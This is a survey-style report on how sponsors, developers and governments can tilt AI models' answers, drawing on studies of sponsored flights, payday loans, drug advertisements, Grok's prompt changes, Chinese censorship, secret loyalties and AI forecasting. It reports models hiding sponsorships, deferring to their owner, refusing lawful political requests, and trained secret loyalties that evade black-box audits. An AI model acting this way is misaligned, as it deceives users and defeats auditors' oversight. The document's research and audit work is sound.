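System prompts have a particularly strong influence on models because developers train them to follow operators' instructions, and often to put these above the user's when the two conflict. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Just Ask for a Table* that this ranking is why even a mild hint about sponsors works. An advertisement lacks this authority and may do no more than describe a product. But a model processes a description of a drug's benefits together with the patient's symptoms, and may draw on it when choosing a treatment.

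Neither kind of text has to make the assistant noticeably worse at other tasks. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that works personalised advertisements into its answers. Instructing a model to do this lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by about 2%. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) cite this and several other experiments as evidence that people often miss advertisements woven into an answer, and can find such answers as helpful as ones without advertising.

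### Sponsored flights in 23 models

In Wu and colleagues' flight test, the system prompt named three sponsoring airlines and suggested that the model favour them, but did not require it. The researchers chose the three at random, so the sponsored flight was no more likely than its rival to be with a better airline. It cost about $750 more, based on the midpoints of the price ranges. The researchers varied whether the customer's occupation and circumstances suggested wealth or hardship, and whether the model answered directly or reasoned first. They tested 23 models, with 100 trials in each condition.

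Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time. Most models recommended it less often to poorer customers, and only 8 of the 23 stayed above 50% for that group. Grok 4.1 Fast still recommended it to them 80% of the time and Qwen-3 Next 70%, while only Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus fell below 30%. These figures come from the April 2026 version of the paper, which the researchers revised in August.

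Reasoning widened the gap between rich and poor customers. It raised the rate by an average of 17.5 percentage points for well-off customers and lowered it by 9 points for poorer ones, though the decrease could be due to chance. Some of this gap may be unrelated to sponsorship, because a model might predict that richer travellers are more willing to pay extra. Larger models treated customers better than smaller ones did in the Claude and Gemini families, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

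When customers could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average, compared with 31.5% when customers could afford neither. Wu and colleagues suggest that models avoided the more expensive flight in the first case partly because recommending it was unlikely to lead to a sale.

To separate a model's general tendency from its response to money, they fitted this formula:

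P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁)

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of its rival, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A high β means that the model's recommendation depends strongly on how much the extra cost would hurt the customer, and a high γ means that it depends strongly on the commission. Most models had a positive β, but γ varied in sign and was often near zero. Most of the bias towards the sponsor came from α, the tendency to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of the prices, the customer's wealth or the commission.

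Rewording the system prompt without changing its meaning made no significant difference. Adding an instruction about whose interests to serve did make a difference, though sometimes in the wrong direction. Many models shifted toward the customer or the company as instructed, but few complied fully. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often after almost every instruction, and their rate often exceeded 90% even when the prompt told them to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, answering without reasoning, recommended it far less often after any of the instructions. An honest operator that tells a model to put customers first would still have to check that the instruction works.

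*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the researchers equate the best flight with the cheapest. It also objects that they have shown only that models follow instructions, which is good for safety. The researchers assigned sponsors at random, so the more expensive flight was not better on average, though some travellers would pay more for a better airline. The second objection is right about what the test measures. The researchers wrote the prompt, so the result is not evidence that ChatGPT or any other product steers its users. But obedience does not fully explain the result, because two models pushed the sponsored flight harder when the prompt told them to serve the customer.

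### What customers heard about the sponsor

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway, whether it then described that flight more favourably than the requested one, and whether it failed to disclose the sponsorship. The table gives results for five models that reasoned before answering. The first figure in each cell is for poorer customers and the second for well-off ones.

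| Model | Brought up the sponsored flight | If so, favoured it | If so, hid the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% / 100% | 93% / 97% | 38% / 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% / 93% | 18% / 43% | 84% / 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% / 93% | 3% / 34% | 74% / 65% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 55% / 31% | 55% / 77% | 61% / 76% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56% / 69% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

The paper's text gives lower figures, 28% and 50%, for how often Claude 4.5 Opus brought up the sponsored flight, but by either set of figures it did so fairly often.

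The researchers detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. Most models also gave the price of the sponsored flight. On average, models left the price out of 21% of answers, mainly because of older models such as GPT-3.5, which omitted it 92% of the time. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not say it was sponsored in 65% of answers on average.

Models that promoted the sponsor less were not necessarily more open about the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast promoted the sponsor most strongly but usually disclosed the connection. Claude 4.5 Opus never praised the sponsored flight above the requested one, but it almost never explained why it had mentioned that flight. View from the Wing points out that the customers had not asked about sponsorship. But customers who see no sign of a sponsor have little reason to ask, and consumer protection law may require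 disclosure whether or not they do.

### Study aids and payday loans

In another test by Wu and colleagues, a student asked for help with a maths problem, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote study services such as Chegg when necessary for the user's benefit. All the models tried to solve the problem themselves, which left no obvious need for the service. Grok 4.1 Fast still mentioned a sponsor in 47% of answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

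The same condition applied in a test with payday lenders, which offer short-term, high-cost loans to people with poor credit or urgent bills. This time the user described serious money troubles and asked for advice. Nine of the ten models recommended a sponsored lender more than 60% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next reached 100% in some conditions. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended one at most 1% of the time.

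The OpenAI models ignored the harmless sponsor and promoted the harmful one, while Claude 4.5 Opus did roughly the opposite. A model's behaviour with one kind of sponsor doesn't reliably predict its behaviour with another, so an operator who has tested an assistant only on flights can't assume it will give sound advice about debt.

### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and on two OpenAI models from the original study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The OpenAI models averaged 53.0%. With 100 trials per model, each model's rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

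The researchers then tried adding requests to the user's message. The most effective one was about thirty tokens long and asked for a neutral comparison table before anything else. It cut sponsored recommendations to 1.0% for the ten models and to zero for the two from OpenAI.

One likely reason is that what a model has already written affects what it writes next. After comparing two similar flights, one twice the price of the other, it would have to recommend the more expensive one directly below evidence against it. The request also gives the model a specific task from the user that competes with the operator's vague hint.

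Asking for a table suits the flight test unusually well because there were only two options, the model had access to both, and the important difference was a number. A table would help much less if the operator had removed the cheaper flight from the search results or chosen columns that flattered the sponsor. It would also do little against a slight bias towards one of two hotels of similar value. Users also have to know to ask for a table.

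For payday loans, the ten models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. Maier and colleagues see no similar remedy here, because a comparison of lenders would not help someone who shouldn't borrow from any of them. They conclude that protection has to come from the model's own safety training. They counted promotions by searching for lenders' names and terms such as "payday loan", which also counts warnings. After checking 30 answers by hand, they put the overcount below 2%, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate several times higher.

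The replication confirms the direction of the flight result more firmly than its size. Maier and colleagues put the original α for GPT-3.5, about 0.85, through the logistic function σ and get a rate of 70%, reasonably close to the 61% they observed. But Wu and colleagues call their α figures base recommendation rates, and all of them lie between 0 and 1. Claude 4.5 Opus has an α of zero. Putting that through σ would mean it recommends the sponsored flight half the time, while reading it as a rate would mean it never does, which fits its behaviour much better. If the α figures are rates, the original rate was about 85% for GPT-3.5 and between 77% and 100% for GPT-4o, compared with 45% for GPT-4o in the replication. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o between the two studies, as Maier and colleagues suggest.

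Small technical choices also had large effects. Both teams used another AI model to classify the answers. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, this judge was given the tested model's private reasoning as well as its answer to the customer. The reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, so the judge classified the sponsorship as disclosed. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original paper. Giving the judge only what the customer would see removed the error.

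### Drug advertisements beside a patient's case

The flight experiments gave models a hint to favour someone. Omar and colleagues at Harvard and Mount Sinai in New York tested whether an advertisement would influence models' drug recommendations without such a hint. Their study, "Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence", appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026.

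*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a test of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, using 33 cases written by physicians. In the main experiment, the model chose between four drugs for the patient, either from the case alone or with a real drug advertisement, clearly labelled as paid, immediately before it. The advertisement described the drug without asking the model to recommend it, and nothing else changed. Models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. The researchers analysed 258,559 responses in all.

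The effect of reading advertising depended heavily on the model's developer. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), a Swiss doctor's summary of the study, reports an effect of more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. A model that reads advertising is therefore not bound to be swayed by it, although the study could not show why the models differed.

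In four combinations of model and case, the model always chose the advertised drug with the advertisement and never without it. Two models switched this way to dapagliflozin for heart failure. Models often give the same answer each time they receive the same question, so a small influence can change every answer when the choice is close. A complete switch therefore does not necessarily mean that the advertisement outweighed the medical facts.

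*AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a press release from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, describes another study, in which researchers in Japan and the United States analysed about 880,000 drug recommendations from five models. Several products were available for each combination of disease and active ingredient, but on average a single product received 97.5% of the first recommendations. The models also tended to prefer brand-name drugs to cheaper generic versions. Drug companies would benefit from that preference, but the release describes no payment or advertising behind it, and brand names may be more common in the text that models learn from. Omar and colleagues could attribute their result to advertising because they had the same models' answers to the same cases without advertising.

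Advertisements mostly shifted models' recommendations among medically acceptable treatments, much as a slight tilt in the simple model changes only close decisions. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This is reassuring about the immediate danger to patients, but it makes the influence harder to detect. Prosecutors could compare Practice Fusion's menu with official guidance and see that it offered opioids to the wrong patients, but the same comparison would reveal nothing wrong with most of the answers that the drug advertisements changed.

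The advertisement's influence was hard to detect from the answers. When models explained their choices in their own words, they mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of responses, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. When they chose the advertised drug, their responses repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% otherwise. The models' stated confidence did not change.

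The researchers tested one advertisement and one question at a time, using models as they stood in February 2026, and did not test specialised medical tools. They also did not examine whether doctors or patients acted differently as a result, so the 12.6-point difference can't be converted into a number of extra prescriptions, which Li and Zhou could work out for Practice Fusion's alert.

### What companies do with advertising today

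Advertising in general-purpose assistants is recent. According to Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, a paper from an advertising industry body, OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and by March it planned to show them to all users in the United States on free and low-cost plans. OpenAI's biggest rivals presented themselves as free of advertising and, in Super Bowl commercials, called advertising a threat to the integrity of chatbots.

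Qiu and Mei compiled the companies' official descriptions of their practices as of May 2026.

| Service | Practice according to the company |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled advertisements below answers for some users of the free and Go plans; no influence on answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements below the answer, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Advertisements above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summary |
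| Meta AI | Conversations may help to personalise advertisements elsewhere on Meta's platforms; no paid placement in chats disclosed |
| Perplexity | Product listings that users can buy from directly; advertisers cannot pay to appear |
| Claude | No advertisements, advertiser influence or unrequested product placement |

These arrangements differ from the experiments. Wu and colleagues put the sponsors' names in the system prompt, and Omar and colleagues put the advertisement in the model's input. An advertisement that a company adds below a finished answer can't have changed that answer if the model never saw it. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented service that auctions places inside the generated text. The experiments therefore measure what models would do if a company dropped this separation, not how much any of the six services tilts its advice now.

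The companies' statements do not prove that there is no tilt, either. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) say they know of only one audit of advertisements in a working chatbot. It found that ChatGPT does place advertisements below its answers and separate from the text. To confirm that advertisers also have no influence on the answers, an auditor would need to know what input the model receives before it answers, or compare many answers to the same questions with and without a sponsor.

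The promises also apply only to the developers' own services. OpenAI's statement covers ChatGPT, but a travel agency or shop can build an assistant on a similar model and write its own system prompt. The flight test uses this situation, and its results are most relevant there. Wu and colleagues conclude that each website should have to show that its own chatbot puts users first, whatever the model's developer has promised about its own service.

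There is little sign so far that the drug advertisement experiment describes current practice in medicine. *Pharma in Google AI Mode*, a report by the search advertising tracker Adthena, covers 50,000 US advertisements in Google's conversational search service. None came from a major drug manufacturer or leading prescription brand, though some were for Medicare plan comparisons and over-the-counter brands such as Vicks. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review, identified only two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand choices in consumer health chatbots. Neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering, but two studies are too few to rule it out.

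Some advertisements already enter models' input through outside tools. An AI agent that searches for a product or hotel often calls another company's server, using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, and the server's reply becomes part of the model's input. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 public servers of this kind and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. They could not see servers that required a login, so the true number is probably higher.

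Most of the paid content whose type could be identified was affiliate links, which earn the server's operator a commission if the user buys something. The operator may have added such a link to a result that would have appeared anyway, in which case the advice need not have changed. Paid items inserted as extra results were much rarer (197 on nine servers), but they can change which products an agent sees and in what order.

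Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements that Pouryousef and colleagues checked carried an explicit label, and 42.2% contained none of the five kinds of disclosure they looked for, such as the advertiser's name. Even a clear label may never reach the user, because it is only text in the model's input and the model may omit it. In Omar and colleagues' study, about 70% of the models' explanations did not mention the advertisement, although it was clearly labelled. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that servers mark each advertisement in a separate data field, so that the user's software can display the label regardless of what the model writes.

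## AI models shaped by their owners or by governments

An airline that wants an AI assistant to favour its flights has to pay the operator, and its influence ends when the operator deletes the instruction. A developer can change the model itself, and every operator that builds on the model inherits the change. Governments can influence models by regulating developers, by buying their products or by controlling what the press prints. They usually want to influence people's beliefs rather than their purchases, and a political opinion is harder to check than the price of a flight.

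### How training and retrieval change a model's answers

A model first learns by predicting text, so its answers on a subject depend on what its training data contains about that subject. Waight, Yang and colleagues studied this effect for China in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They compared a public collection of training text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents. Among Chinese-language documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

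The researchers then gave an open-weight model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on such articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. After 64,000, the model described China as democratic when asked whether it was an autocracy (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*). The original model had called it an autocracy.

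Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared the answers blind and judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, the models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the training experiment, because people writing in different languages may disagree for many reasons besides state control. They also don't show that China's government set out to influence American models.

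A small preference in how developers grade answers during the next stage of training can have a large effect. In a common version of the method, a setting called β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. If training fully succeeds, the result follows this rule:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(score advantage / β)

Suppose a model describes its owner favourably in half of its answers, the graders use a ten-point scale and β is 1. If favourable descriptions score half a point higher on average, their share rises from 50% to 62%. If they score two points higher, it rises to 88%. The extra half point could come from a line in the graders' instructions or from graders who share an outlook.

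Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a model's ideological lean comes from grading. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region of origin affects its training text, languages and moderation rules all at once, and that outsiders find these influences hard to separate.

The choice of retrieved sources can shift answers without any change to the model, as it apparently did in the Japanese voting advice.

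A bias learned in training is harder to find than one in a system prompt. A system prompt is a short text, so an investigator can read it and compare it with earlier versions. A political preference learned in training is spread across billions of numbers, and nobody can read it there as they would read a sentence. The training data might contain clues, but developers seldom publish it, and the relevant documents may be a tiny part of it. A developer can also delete an instruction in minutes, but may have to retrain the model to remove something it has learned.

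### Grok's instructions and Elon Musk's opinions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on Musk's social network, X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions. One of those questions was about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

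xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, xAI said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company reversed it and promised more checks. Grok's system prompts later appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

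xAI blamed an unauthorized employee after its chatbot, Grok, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations with users. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that the company did not identify the employee or disclose how they had altered the model. Grok told users that its instructions required it to accept the theory as real, but models often invent such details. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, grew up in South Africa and had made similar claims, so the change moved Grok toward his stated views. There is no public evidence that he asked for it. The employee may have acted alone, as xAI maintains, but outsiders can't check.

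xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, The Decoder notes. On that occasion users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

In July 2025, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own as an AI, but could identify xAI as its maker and searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the system prompt to discourage this. If that explanation is right, Grok had learned to defer to its owner without any instruction to do so.

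Both episodes came to light because the bias was easy to see. In May, the instruction affected even answers about baseball. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, users might have taken them for ordinary mistakes. In July, Grok displayed its searches for Musk's opinions. A model that had learned those opinions during training could have given the same answers without searching.

Later evidence on Grok's politics is thin. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study that put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots. Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right, while those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left. Grok also made the most factual errors about elections, with at least one in nearly 52% of its answers. But the study tested the chatbots at only one point in time, so it can't show whether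 Grok had moved to the right or whether Musk had anything to do with it. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same questions regularly and compare the timing of any shift with the dates of known changes to Grok. Published system prompts give some of those dates, but not the dates of changes in training.

### Answers required by the Chinese state

Chinese regulations that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

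Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five from the United States. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models that the researchers checked, although two of the Chinese models were also within that range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. This may have been censorship, but a model trained on little text about him could also have made the same error.

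Chinese training text alone doesn't explain the refusals. The Chinese models also refused far more often than the American ones when asked in English, and the gap between the two groups was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 rules. This is consistent with regulation having an effect, but ChatGLM also came out of academic research, and one early model isn't enough to separate the two explanations. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that the rules caused the refusals.

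*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence from a paired test. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often models refused the requests in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
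|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain a gap of 62 percentage points between otherwise identical requests. Kimi, for instance, planned a petition for a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

The refusals also fit a finding from research on Chinese censorship that the state worries more about people organising than about people complaining. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise others and 32.6% of requests that only expressed a view. They even refused 53.7% of requests to organise in support of the government. But they refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When asked to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the models recognised such criticism about 95% of the time,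 so the refusals were not due to confusion. Developers may find it safer to block too much than too little, though Liu and colleagues could not test this.

In Chinese, the gap between domestic and foreign requests shrank to about 20 points, partly because the models more often sidestepped requests without openly refusing. They did this in 23% of their Chinese answers and 2% of their English ones. An auditor who counted only refusals would miss these evasions. A restriction built into a model's weights can also spread abroad with every copy, whereas a filter on the developer's own service affects only people who use that service. The experiment couldn't show which of the two caused the models' behavior.

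The US models' refusals complicate the explanation, because Chinese regulators don't approve those models. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found similar refusals for other countries. The board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, had researchers in Australia ask ten models, nearly all of them American, for material criticising governments. Osmonbekov reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five requested flyers criticising Donald Trump and none of the five criticising Xi Jinping. Google's Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia, although those laws did not apply to someone in Australia.

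These refusals favour repressive governments, but nothing suggests that those governments asked for them. The developers may have wanted to protect users from prosecution. They could have chosen otherwise, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government has tried to influence models as a customer. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order requires vendors to be open about any partisan judgments built into their models. They can comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results, and the government should avoid demanding its weights. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms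 and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

A December 2025 memo from the White House budget director, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), set out the details. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask about system prompts, filters and changes made by resellers, and request results from tests that use pairs of political prompts. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

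On a generous reading, these rules protect against capture. An agency that used them fully would know far more about its assistant than the travellers in Wu and colleagues' flight test could have known about theirs. It could also learn what a Chinese developer had changed to satisfy Chinese regulators, because the memo covers changes made to comply with any foreign government's regulations.

But the memo does not ask about changes made to please the buyer, the US government. The order gives one example of an ideological dogma, "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), which is a target of the administration that wrote the order. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* questions what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), a March 2026 draft contract clause from the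 General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, repeated the example. The clause would let the government judge whether a model complied and suspend its use until satisfied.

The GSA revised the clause after complaints, but in August a coalition of civil liberties groups still called the neutrality requirements ill-defined and asked the agency to drop them, according to EPIC (2026), a member of the coalition. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the principles, Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The GSA's contract language took effect on October 19 with some of the changes industry had requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The Pentagon's own guidance was public four days later, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon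 issues guidance on AI procurements*.

By contrast, Hickok (2026) worries in *Lawfare* that the rules are too weak because vendors can evaluate their own models. Vendors could then pick tests on which their models do well, as developers can with benchmarks.

The disclosure and paired prompts in the policy would serve any administration equally well, since a test that swaps one party's name for the other's works the same way whichever party is in power. But the policy also lets an official decide which ideas count as dogma, and that decision depends on who is in power. A vendor that fears losing contracts may adjust its model without being asked. Testing whether the order has changed any model's answers would require asking the same products the same questions before and after it.

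### Secret loyalties

So far, the public has known about the pressure on the developer or could see its effects. A *secret loyalty* would be harder to discover. A model has one if someone has trained it to covertly advance a particular person's or organisation's interests while otherwise behaving normally. Unlike ordinary political bias, a secret loyalty is deliberate and hidden by definition. The beneficiary could be a company, a politician or a foreign state.

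No deployed model is publicly known to have a secret loyalty. The evidence that a model could have one comes from laboratory research. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models with secret loyalties and found them hard to identify by questioning alone. Existing methods for uncovering hidden objectives work best with access to a model's internals or training data.

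Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that US agencies have good reason to search AI models for hidden loyalty to a foreign government or an AI company, but much less reason to search for loyalty to the president. Yet the executive branch has leverage over developers, because it buys their models, controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases against them. The three researchers want Congress to set up an independent technical team to test the models that government uses. They argue from motive and opportunity, and don't allege that any official has asked for a model loyal to the president. Congress has political interests too, but a second examiner with different interests would make loyalty to either side harder to hide.

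### Partisan websites in election answers

Outsiders with no power over the developer can also tilt chatbots' political answers by publishing material for the chatbots to find. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested this before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Its analysts asked seven chatbots about election subjects covered by 12 websites that look like local newspapers but have partisan backers, six on the left and six on the right. For example, the Republican-aligned group One Nation backs The Alaska Navigator.

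The chatbots cited at least one partisan news site in 48.2% of 168 answers, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 13 answers (7.7%), a partisan site was the only source named in the text. ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%). With so few answers per chatbot, smaller differences between chatbots may be due to chance.

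Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more during the period, which could explain the gap without any preference by the developers. Companies with very different owners had the same problem, so a shared weakness in how chatbots choose sources is a more likely cause than an owner's politics.

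NewsGuard chose its prompts with these sites in mind, so the 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that labels unreliable sources in chatbots' answers, so it benefits from drawing attention to the problem. The audit counted citations and did not measure whether the answers favoured a party or changed anyone's vote.

Chatbots may still handle foreign propaganda better than search engines do. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test carried out with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. A developer can reduce this kind of bias by choosing and labelling its sources better, and it has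 little reason not to, unlike an owner or a government that wants the bias.

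## AI forecasting systems and what scoring can reveal

An AI forecasting system estimates the probability of an event, such as a party winning an election or a deficit staying below its ceiling. These estimates are easier to check than political opinions because anyone who keeps them can later compare them with the outcomes. Such comparisons show that the best systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters, but a small bias is much harder to detect this way.

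### From question to probability

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents separately research a yes-or-no question that has a deadline. Each agent writes search queries, reads the news it finds, decides what to look up next and then gives a probability with its reasoning.

The system needs several agents because a single run is unreliable. One agent may miss an important article, and another may start from the wrong idea of how often such events happen. Averaging the runs corrects much of this error. When the researchers asked a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, it did worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They therefore gave a supervisor agent the narrower job of finding where the agents disagree and running further searches to settle those points.

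A formula then moves the combined probability away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it. For example, a model may give 60% to an event whose true chance is 85%.

### Accuracy against human forecasters

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

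ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms, and a computer generates the others from data such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the differences between several AI systems and the superforecasters were no longer statistically significant. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often need judgement about one-off events.

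A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good. The superforecasters in this comparison last answered in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems are being compared with human performance at a single point in time. The institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

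Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or bots, the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a draw.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
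| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, a bot was in first place on August 20, 2026, and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

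Results from live contests are more trustworthy than a developer's tests on past events, because in those tests the system's searches can return the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date, even though they had tried to exclude it. They removed the suspect results and found other ways to check their scores, but a less careful developer could report scores inflated by leaked answers.

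### Where a configuring party could shift a forecast

Researchers have measured how wording and sources shift forecasts, and users have complained about the rules for deciding outcomes. For the weights, the final adjustment and the choice of forecasts to publish, the evidence shows only that they offer a configuring party similar opportunities. None of this research documents a configuring party using any of these on purpose.

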